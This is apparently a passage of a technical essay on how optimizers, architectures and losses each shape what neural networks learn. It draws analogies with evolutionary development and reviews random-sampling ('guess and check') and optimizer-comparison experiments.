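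The architecture can also change what a penalty favours. If a weight is written as u² − v², the penalty u² + v² is smallest for a given weight when one of the squares is zero. Penalizing u² + v² therefore has the same effect on the best solution as penalizing the absolute value of the weight, so the loss itself favours a point near (0, 2.5). Jacobs and colleagues describe the same equivalence for weights written as products.

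When the weights are written as differences of squares, training changes *w*₁ and *w*₂ as gradient descent would if each weight had its own learning rate, proportional to √(w² + 4α⁴). We could therefore attribute the result either to a new architecture with the old optimizer or to the old architecture with a new optimizer. An engineer who changed the network's layers would choose the first description, but both describe the same path. Anyone making a claim about optimizer bias thus needs to specify which numbers the optimizer adjusts.

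### General results for linear models

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examines linear models with more weights than training examples, and asks which of the solutions that fit the training data exactly an optimizer reaches. For losses such as squared error, gradient descent reaches the one closest to its starting weights. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can move the weights only in the directions those inputs provide, and only one exact solution can be reached that way. The learning rate and the choice of random batches do not change this solution, provided training converges. Momentum, which carries over part of each step to the next, does not change it either if training starts at zero.

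The other optimizers are less predictable. In the two-weight example, sign descent found the perfect solution whose largest weight is smallest, and coordinate descent found the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a single training example and a start at zero, each optimizer finds the smallest solution by its own measure of size, but Gunasekar and colleagues show that this can fail with more data. In their example, with three weights and two training examples, a related optimizer missed the smallest solution by its own measure even in the limit of infinitely small steps.

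The losses common in two-class classification behave differently. The logistic loss, for example, keeps falling as the model becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever. Only the ratio between the weights affects which class the model chooses. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

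In this setting the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but this can take a very long time. Suppose our single example, with inputs 1 and 2, belongs to the positive class and the loss is e^(−(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂)). Gradient descent again moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), so the ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ approaches 0.5 from any start. If the weights start at (3, 0), they pass through (13, 20), where the loss is about 10⁻²³ but the ratio is still 0.65. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the final direction generally shrinks only as 1/log *t* after *t* steps, while the loss falls as 1/*t*.

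Gunasekar and colleagues extended this result to sign descent, coordinate descent and similar methods under the closely related exponential loss. If the steps are small enough, each method approaches the largest margin under its own measure of distance from any starting point. But for AdaGrad, an earlier relative of Adam, the starting point and learning rate can have a lasting effect on the solution. The loss therefore helps determine how much the optimizer's history affects the final solution, as well as which solutions count as good.

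These are theorems about linear models, and large networks have more sources of preference. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared training runs at equal training loss, the effect of the learning rate on their measurements largely disappeared, while the effect of Adam-style rescaling remained. Network width, batch size and the statistics of the data also had their own effects.

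### The parameter-function map as development

One comparison with biology gives the role of development to the parameter-function map, the rule by which the architecture turns weights into a function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define it as

M: θ ↦ f_θ

Here θ is a setting of all the weights and f_θ is the function that the network computes with them. The weights correspond to the genotype, the function to the phenotype and the loss to fitness. Drawing weights at random is equivalent to G-sampling in the RNA studies, on which Louis also worked.

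The two-weight model shows how an architecture can bias this map before any training. If we draw *u*₁ and *v*₁ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the difference of their squares has a standard deviation of 2 and falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 13 percent of the time. If we instead drew *w*₁ directly from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, it would fall in that range about 4 percent of the time. Every value remains possible, but the difference of squares produces near-zero weights about three times as often. Biologists would call this a bias in production, because it arises before any loss ranks the results.

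The optimizer has no obvious counterpart in this comparison. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) treat it as the process that searches among genotypes. They compare the probability that training reaches a function with the probability that random weights produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. If the two probabilities match, the result can be attributed to the map from weights to functions, and the optimizer adds no bias relative to this baseline. In their experiments, the probabilities matched to a first approximation.

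Studies of RNA also suggest why a search might behave like random sampling. Schaper and Louis found in *The arrival of the frequent* (2014) that common RNA shapes can spread because they arise first, even when much fitter shapes are accessible. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as a network classified every training example correctly, so functions that are easy to find would have a similar advantage. They call the analogy intriguing but say it needs further study.

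Other authors give the optimizer a more specific role. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treats the regulatory connections between genes as parameters and natural selection as the optimizer. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) instead compares the covariance of genotypes in a population to the matrix that some optimizers multiply the gradient by. Lande's equation, Δz̄ = **G**β, has the same form, with selection supplying the gradient β and genetic variation supplying the matrix **G**.

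The choice affects whether optimizer bias resembles selection or the supply of variation. In the earlier genetic example, two traits each had a variance of 1, and their covariance was 0.9. If an optimizer multiplied the gradient of our loss by their covariance matrix, it would move in the direction (2.8, 2.9) instead of (1, 2), and from (0, 0) it would end near (1.63, 1.69). The loss is unchanged, so the shift comes entirely from the equation's term for available variation. On this point, comparing the optimizer to the covariance matrix is more precise than treating the whole optimizer as selection, because the second approach combines what the loss favours with how readily the weights can change.

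### Training as development

Another comparison treats training as development. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, start from the written description of an algorithm. Development is everything that turns this description into a trained model, including writing the code, running it and adjusting the weights. The population is the set of algorithms that researchers publish each year, and selection occurs when researchers adopt some and abandon others.

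Kaznatcheev and Kording compare the weights to a developing body and their adjustment to the way blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissues that need oxygen. The optimizer is then part of the developmental system. If the same description tends to produce some trained models rather than others, that tendency fits the 1985 definition of a developmental constraint, whether it comes from the architecture or the optimizer. The training loss is also part of development, because it guides how the model forms, while fitness is the algorithm's success among researchers.

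Kaznatcheev and Kording focus mainly on what they call deconstraints, changes that let one part of a system adjust automatically to another. Programmers once had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and a mismatch could ruin the model. Software now derives the gradient automatically, so a programmer can change the loss without rewriting the gradient code. They list Adam as another example because it adjusts the step sizes of different weights relative to one another. They acknowledge that their account is qualitative and that scientists, rather than algorithms, might be the right units of selection.

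Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structures form inside a network during training, also treats training as development. It does not need a population of algorithms, just as an embryologist can study a single embryo without studying evolution.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, separate the sources differently, by evolving the starting weights while keeping the optimizer fixed. In their simulations, each network inherits starting weights with random changes and is then trained by gradient descent during its "lifetime". The networks that perform best after training become parents, but they pass on only the weights they had before training. On a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations reduced the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to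 148, although the inherited weights performed no better before training.

| | Map as development | Training as development | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Description of the algorithm | Starting weights |
| Phenotype | Function the network computes | Trained model's behaviour | Behaviour after training |
| Basis of selection | Training loss | Success among researchers | Performance after training |
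| Place of the optimizer | Search among genotypes | Part of development | Learning within one lifetime |

Calling optimizer bias a "developmental constraint" is therefore correct under one comparison and misleading under another. The map comparison is the better starting point for separating loss preference from optimizer bias, because it gives the loss and the architecture different roles. Treating training as development puts the loss, the architecture and the optimizer on the same side of the distinction between production and selection. This second comparison is more useful for asking why the same training recipe keeps producing similar networks.

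### Where the comparisons break down

Unlike mutation, which is random with respect to fitness, gradient descent computes each step from the loss. To test how much this matters, we can replace gradient descent with a blind search in the two-weight model. Starting at (0, 0), we repeatedly add an independent random change of about 0.01 to each weight and keep the changes only if the loss falls. At first, about half of the changes lower the loss. Their sideways movements cancel on average, so the search heads towards (1, 2), but individual runs end scattered along the line, typically about 0.17 from that point.

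If the random changes to the two weights had a correlation of 0.9, the search would head for about (1.63, 1.69) instead, as the optimizer with the genetic matrix did. A bias in mutation can therefore have the same average effect as a bias in the optimizer. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) shows that a class of evolutionary algorithms based on a model of natural evolution is formally equivalent to SGD, so blind mutation does not by itself make evolution and gradient descent reach different results.

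The causes of a preference are easier to separate in evolution, where biologists can count variants before and after selection, as they did with cervical ribs. In the blind search, we could similarly record every random change, including those rejected for their loss, and so distinguish changes that never occurred from those that occurred and failed. Gradient descent produces no rejected changes. The loss and the update rule determine each step together, so a training run has no direct equivalent of the biologists' counts.

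A training run also follows one setting of the weights instead of a population, so a run that ends at (3.4, 0.8) never compares that solution with (1, 2). *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution* describes a population as a distribution that can move only in proportion to its spread. Gradient descent can move a single setting of the weights even though that setting has no spread.

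Researchers can train many networks from different random starts to get a distribution of results. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million for each experiment. The networks do not compete or pass anything on to one another, so they resemble many separate lineages more than a single evolving population.

Treating training as development avoids some of these problems, since an embryo also follows a single path and its cells respond to signals as it grows. But training compares the network's answers with the right ones at every step and adjusts the network accordingly, while an embryo gets no such feedback about how well the adult will survive. The task therefore shapes the network far more directly than an animal's future environment shapes its embryo.

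## Experiments that replace the optimizer with random sampling

A network may generalize well because of its optimizer, or because most networks that fit the training data generalize well, in which case almost any kind of search would find a good one. Researchers can test the second explanation by replacing the optimizer with random sampling. They repeatedly draw all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly, then measure that network's accuracy on new examples. They call this procedure guess and check.

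In the earlier model with two weights, gradient descent from (0, 0) always ended at (1, 2). If we accept near misses, guess and check would instead return points scattered along the line of perfect fits. Any preference among those points would come from the model, the data and the distribution of random weights.

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalize well fill most of the region of low training loss. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume of a set of weights as its share of the probability after discarding all weights that do not fit the data. Suppose one random network in a million fits the data, and 95 of every 100 that fit also do well on new examples. The good solutions then have a volume of 0.95, even though they are rare among all networks.

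### Simple functions in untrained networks

The idea grew out of work by Valle Pérez and colleagues, who examined random networks before any training. One of their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different ones. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. The frequency of the *r*-th most common function was close to

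P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

The most common function therefore accounts for about one draw in 89. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten.

The common functions were simple, in that a short description could specify all 128 answers. A function that always answers yes is an extreme example. Changing the distribution of the random weights had little effect on the frequencies. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs also tended to produce simple labellings. This bias helps only if the right answers follow a simple rule. When the researchers trained the small network on more complex functions, it made more errors on new inputs.

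A theorem connects the ease of guessing a solution with how well it should generalize. Suppose random weights fit *m* training examples with probability *P*. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the average error ε of the networks that fit satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about 5.5 percent if *P* is 10⁻²⁰, and 21 percent if *P* is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If *P* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the probability that coin flips would match 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the limit is about 51 percent, which doesn't guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

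The theorem applies to random sampling. To extend it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region almost uniformly.

### Random sampling and SGD on 10,000 images

Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption with networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as even or odd. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and treated each list of 100 test answers as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such lists, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the results from both SGD and random sampling. For each of these common functions, the probability that SGD produced it was usually within a factor of ten of the probability that random sampling did. The average test error was slightly higher for SGD (1.88 percent) than for random sampling (1.61 percent).

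However, guessing weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues calculated what random networks would do from a Gaussian process, a mathematical description that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. Their SGD networks had 1,024 units per hidden layer, so the comparison depends on how well the approximation describes networks of that size.

The agreement also depended on the data. When the researchers replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones, SGD's average error rose to 13.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for random sampling. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3 percent of the random-sampling results but only 24.3 percent of the SGD results. Simple functions fit the data less well when some labels are wrong, so the architecture favours a few solutions less strongly. The optimizer therefore had more influence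 on the outcome, and in this case it increased the error.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why overparameterized networks generalize at all from how tuning can improve their generalization. Coin flips would give an error rate of 50 percent, so a rate near 2 percent requires a large bias towards functions that generalize well, and random sampling already has one. Changing the optimizer's settings can still make the difference between an error rate of 2 percent and one of 1 percent, which may matter a great deal to an engineer.

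### Guess and check with up to 32 examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran guess and check on actual networks. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 2 to 32 training examples.

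The experiments use small training sets because random guessing would take too many attempts on larger ones. Coin flips would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in four billion. A network's guesses are not coin flips, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

Guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, even though the same network could classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues proposed that the volume hypothesis explains this result and that the optimizer's own bias plays a secondary role.

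Chiang and colleagues also trained networks on larger datasets using searches without gradients, including one that changes a single weight at a time. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But they acknowledge in slides for a talk that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that builds on its best solution so far is also an optimizer and may have its own biases.

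The result for guess and check depended on the choice of networks to compare. Guess and check stops as soon as every training example is on the right side of the boundary between the classes. SGD keeps lowering the loss after that, which usually moves the boundary farther from the examples. Chiang and colleagues therefore compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights so that large weights alone could not produce a low loss. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this matching.

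Matching networks by loss is a sensible precaution when comparing guess-and-check with SGD. Two networks with no training errors can still have different losses, so a gap between the two methods may partly reflect a difference in loss.

### The criticism by Peleg and Hein

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the original comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from unusually large weights, drawn from between −1 and 1. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny soon after the network classifies the examples correctly. Training then almost stops while the boundary is still close to some examples.

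Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent. The change hardly affected guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number multiplies the network's outputs by that number, which doesn't change which output is highest or how the image is classified.

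They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. Good solutions must therefore have occupied only a small part of the zero-error region in this experiment.

This improvement could come from the loss rather than the optimizer, because networks with no errors can still differ in loss. Peleg and Hein found some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its networks had losses in about the same range as those from guess and check. Among networks with similar losses, the SGD networks were still more accurate on average. That points to optimizer bias, provided the rescaled loss is a fair measure.

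The choice of rescaling can reverse a conclusion. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks improve guess and check. Peleg and Hein reproduced this when they divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights. When they divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, accuracy at a given loss fell as the networks got wider. They therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy over all networks that fit the training data, which needs no rescaling.

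By that measure, widening a network improved SGD but left guess and check mostly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate and either did the same to SGD or left it unchanged, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They found these patterns in three types of network, but used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

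### A case where gradient descent is provably better

Alexander and colleagues studied width and depth in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct a matrix, or table of numbers, from a few measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning every row is a combination of the same few rows. The model forms its answer by multiplying several weight matrices together, and its width is the size of the inner matrices.

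Alexander and colleagues proved that, for some activation functions, guess and check gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The simplest case, with two matrices and no activation function, shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. With enough terms, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Earlier results show that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on the same problem. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

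Depth has the opposite effect. With no activation function and suitably normalized random weights, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, which brings it close to a matrix of rank one and gives the architecture the bias that the task requires.

This contradicts a simple reading of Peleg and Hein, whose deeper networks did worse. But depth has its effect in the theorem because deep products are biased toward the kind of solution that does well on the task. That may not hold for a different architecture or a task with a different kind of answer.

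### Estimating volume with methods from physics

Physicists often need to know how many arrangements of a system have a given energy, even when there are too many to list. Entropy is the logarithm of that number, or of the corresponding volume. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, the physicist Ge Zhang (2022) applied this idea to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and its accuracy increased with depth.

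Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks using molecular dynamics, a method for simulating the motion of atoms. They treated the weights as positions and the loss as energy, and used the simulated motion to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the largest volume generally belonged to networks that performed at least as well on test data as those trained by SGD.

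They call this the high-entropy advantage. In one task it faded when the network was 1,000 units wide, and the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width mainly helps SGD. But the two studies disagree on the basic comparison, with random solutions doing much worse than SGD in one and at least as well in the other.

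In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very few training examples and Yang and colleagues many more. They proposed that this difference explained the conflicting results, and tested training sets of sizes in between.

### How to count networks without listing them

Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to −1 or 1. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify *A* training images and *Q* test images correctly. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates the relative sizes of these numbers with a random walk:

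1. Start with any network. Set every estimate of *g* to 1 and a factor *f* to about 2.72.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by *f*, and add one to its count of visits.
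5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace *f* with its square root and continue.
6. Stop when *f* is so close to 1 that the estimates hardly change.

The acceptance rule makes the walk less likely to move to pairs with high estimates. Suppose 900 networks have one pair of accuracies and 100 have another. An ordinary random walk would spend nine-tenths of its time among the 900. If the estimates have the correct ratio of 9 to 1, the rule makes the walk spend equal time on both pairs. Equal visits therefore suggest that the estimates are in the right proportions.

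To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range about 10 percentage points wide. They chose each range by trial and error so that it contained the peak. Several walks ran at the same time over overlapping parts of the range and sometimes exchanged networks. The slowest count still took 645 hours.

They then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The counts fell so steeply on either side that guess and check would almost always have ended near this accuracy, though it would have taken too long to run.

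### Results for 30, 300 and 600 examples

The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, each with ten classes. They covered the base network, a deeper one with an extra layer, and a wider one with about twice as many weights. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained networks with binary weights using Adam, with gradients computed from either all the examples at once (gradient descent) or small batches (SGD). The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the lead over random sampling in brackets.

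| Dataset | Examples | Network | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 (30.2) | 55.9 (27.4) |
| MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 (25.7) | 46.2 (16.7) |
| MNIST | 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 (28.6) | 58.0 (27.1) |
| MNIST | 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 (16.6) | 78.3 (11.7) |
| MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 (8.3) | 77.0 (6.5) |
| MNIST | 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 (15.4) | 83.6 (14.9) |
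| MNIST | 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 (13.5) | 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 (12.6) | 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST | 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 (11.9) | 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 (27.1) | 56.3 (24.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 (21.2) | 49.9 (17.5) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 (27.8) | 59.0 (25.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Base | 62.1 | 76.5 (14.4) | 69.4 (7.3) |
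| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 61.5 | 72.8 (11.3) | 67.6 (6.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Wider | 62.0 | 77.5 (15.5) | 76.9 (14.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Base | 67.3 | 76.4 (9.1) | 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 65.6 | 71.0 (5.4) | 72.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Wider | 68.1 | 79.6 (11.5) | 79.8 (11.7) |

All 12 leads were smaller with 600 examples than with 30. Four rose between 300 and 600 examples, but only by 0.6 to 4.3 points, and several training results varied by more than that. The peaks also became sharper with more data, so networks that fitted the data differed less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increase.

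The trend is weaker if we compare the ratio of errors instead of the gap in percentage points. On MNIST with 30 examples, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent. With 600 examples it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the shrinking lead on MNIST may therefore only reflect both methods getting closer to 100 percent accuracy.

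Mingard and colleagues' results fit the proposed trend, because SGD matched random sampling more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But their experiment with random labels shows that the number of examples is not the only factor. The studies also differ in their tasks, networks and methods of estimating volume, so the amount of data may not fully explain why Peleg and Hein's results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues.

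The effect of network width is also unsettled. Pakman and colleagues found that the wider network improved random sampling in five of six cases, Peleg and Hein found almost no effect, and Alexander and colleagues proved that greater width is harmful in their model.

### Small networks and the choice of baseline

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and the binary weights that make counting possible are unusual. Six hundred examples is very few. If gradient training's lead kept shrinking as datasets grew, it would be negligible for large ones, but the measurements do not show whether it approaches zero or levels off.

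Random sampling needs a distribution to draw weights from, which is the baseline for measuring the optimizer's bias. Yang and colleagues kept the weights within a chosen range, and Pakman and colleagues made every binary setting equally likely. Rewriting a model's weights as differences of squares, as in the earlier example, can change how often random draws produce a given function. The choice of distribution had little effect in the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues or of Peleg and Hein, who tried several uniform and Gaussian distributions. This is good evidence that the choice matters little for their networks, but it does not make the baseline neutral.

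The name "volume hypothesis" also covers different claims. The claim that most networks that fit the training data generalize well is about their total volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, and Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, mainly study the size of individual regions of low training loss. For example, researchers have found that adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data leads to much smaller regions. This suggests that each bad solution occupies less volume, but there could be many more of them.

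Pakman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that how well a network generalizes depends on the task as well as on the network and its training data. Suppose 99 percent of the networks that fit some data, measured by volume, give one set of answers to new questions, and 1 percent give another. Good solutions then fill 99 percent of the volume if the first set is correct but only 1 percent if the second is, even though the network, the training data and the volumes are the same. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which researchers can measure without knowing the right answers.

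Test accuracy can also hide differences between solutions, so a match in test accuracy alone does not show that the optimizer had no effect. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) through training with AdamW to networks found by randomly sampling low-loss weights. After both kinds had memorized additional noisy data, the sampled networks still had about 95 percent test accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones had dropped to about 75 percent.

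### The parallel with Alberch's thought experiment

Alberch imagined removing selection and keeping development, to see which forms would still appear. Valle Pérez and colleagues did something closely analogous when they sampled untrained networks. No loss function affects the results, but the architecture still determines which function each setting of the weights produces, and a few functions are far more common than the rest. Alberch expected animal forms to cluster in the same way.

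Guess and check differs because it restores a crude form of selection, rejecting every network that fails to fit the data. It also removes the gradual path, since each guess is independent of the last, whereas Alberch's animals would inherit their parents' genes and change by mutation over many generations. A closer biological equivalent would give each embryo a random genome and keep only the embryos that survived.

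Peleg and Hein recorded how many random networks they had to draw for each one that fitted the training data, just as Alberch wanted to record the embryos that died. Deeper networks needed more draws, while width made little difference.

The comparison so far treats the map from weights to functions as development. If all of training counts as development, guess and check removes part of development and keeps a form of selection, the reverse of Alberch's proposal. It is then more like Alberch and Gale's treatment of limb buds, where altering growth showed what growth contributed to the result.

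## Experiments that change the optimizer and keep the loss

Random sampling measures an optimizer's bias against a chosen distribution of weights. Researchers can avoid choosing a distribution by training the same architecture on the same data with two different optimizers. If both runs reach the same loss but produce networks that behave differently, the loss alone can't explain the difference. In the two-weight model, for example, gradient descent and sign descent both reached zero loss but produced different outputs for a new input. Like Alberch and Gale's comparison of frogs and salamanders, this method shows how two systems differ but not how far either is from neutral.

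Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can compute from the smaller set that training can reach, which also depends on the optimizer and the data. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find some solutions because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing on the way to them.

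### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers need to compare the runs at the same loss, because a faster optimizer will otherwise have reached a lower one. Zhang and colleagues showed how misleading a comparison after equal training time can be. They varied the learning rate and, separately, an exponent *p* that controls how strongly the optimizer rescales each weight's step. The optimizer divides the step by *v* raised to the power *p*, where *v* is the recent average of the weight's squared gradient. An exponent of 0 means no rescaling, and 0.5 gives roughly Adam. The table shows the loss that 95 percent of test examples stayed below.

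| Setting changed | After the same number of passes through the data | At the same training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, from 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 1.11 to 2.69 | Between 1.01 and 1.03 |
| Exponent *p*, from 0 to 0.5 | 0.91 to 3.32 | About 0.90 |

Higher exponents seemed to make the worst errors much larger, but the effect almost vanished when models were compared at equal training loss. The exponent still changed how training reached that loss. Some of the inputs were useful, and others were rare and noisy. Raising the exponent from 0 to 0.5 made the steps for the noisy inputs' weights almost six times as large relative to the steps for the useful inputs' weights.

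Networks with equal loss can differ because many patterns of error give the same loss. Suppose one network's errors on two examples are 1 and 1, and another's are 1 and −1. Their squared errors are equal, but lowering every output slightly would reduce the first network's loss and not the second's.

Each optimizer also needs its own learning rate. One experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam. Badly scaled starting weights can also handicap an optimizer, as Peleg and Hein found with SGD.

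The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, also affects the result, so researchers need several runs of each optimizer. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) compares two versions of an optimizer on a language model with 120 million weights. One version had the lower loss at all 138 checkpoints, and the difference was about 0.02 at the end. But the checkpoints came from a single run of each version, so they do not show how much the result would vary with the seed.

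Pascanu and colleagues used most of these controls to compare SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They gave all three the same starting weights and batch size, tuned each separately and averaged the results over ten seeds. The networks learned three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Those trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions. But the researchers stopped training based on test error rather than at a fixed training loss, so the networks may also have differed in loss.

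### Features learned with Adam and gradient descent

Vasudeva and colleagues asked which features, or properties of the input, a network uses. They trained small networks to separate two classes of points. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the left cluster. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that depended only on horizontal position, while Adam produced a bent one that depended on both coordinates.

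At similar training loss, the networks trained with Adam were only 0.32 percentage points more accurate on test data. When the researchers moved the clusters closer together, the gap rose to about 0.6 points. Networks can therefore differ clearly in the features they use while differing only slightly in accuracy.

The gap was larger on a task with 50 yes-or-no inputs. A complicated rule involving eight of them always gave the right answer, and one other input usually matched it. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 97.9 percent with Adam and 89.6 percent with SGD. The researchers then retrained only the last layer to find out what information the earlier layers contained. Predictions of the complicated rule correlated with its true value at 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. For the unreliable input, the correlations were 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

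Vasudeva and colleagues also tested networks on inputs unlike the training data. They trained a network to distinguish images of 0, all marked with a red patch, from images of 1 and 2, all marked with a green one. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 86 percent with Adam and 66.6 percent with SGD. Adam also generally separated the training examples by wider margins, so its training loss may have been lower, which could explain part of the difference.

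Behaviour can also exaggerate how much two networks differ in what they have learned. In another task, each image showed a digit above a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit usually matched the label. On the worst-affected group of images, accuracy was 14.2 percent with Adam and 0.8 percent with SGD. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 84.7 and 71.0 percent. Both networks contained much more information about the vehicles than their original predictions used.

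### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The gradient for this matrix is a sum of separate patterns of change, each with a strength called a singular value. If two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent moves the weights four times as far along the first as along the second. Muon sets both strengths to 1, so it moves the weights equally far along each.

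*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon trains networks nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD across many sizes and architectures. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) looks for a drawback to this speed. In a simple two-layer network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns one pattern at a time, beginning with the strongest. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate, so it finishes learning the weakest first.

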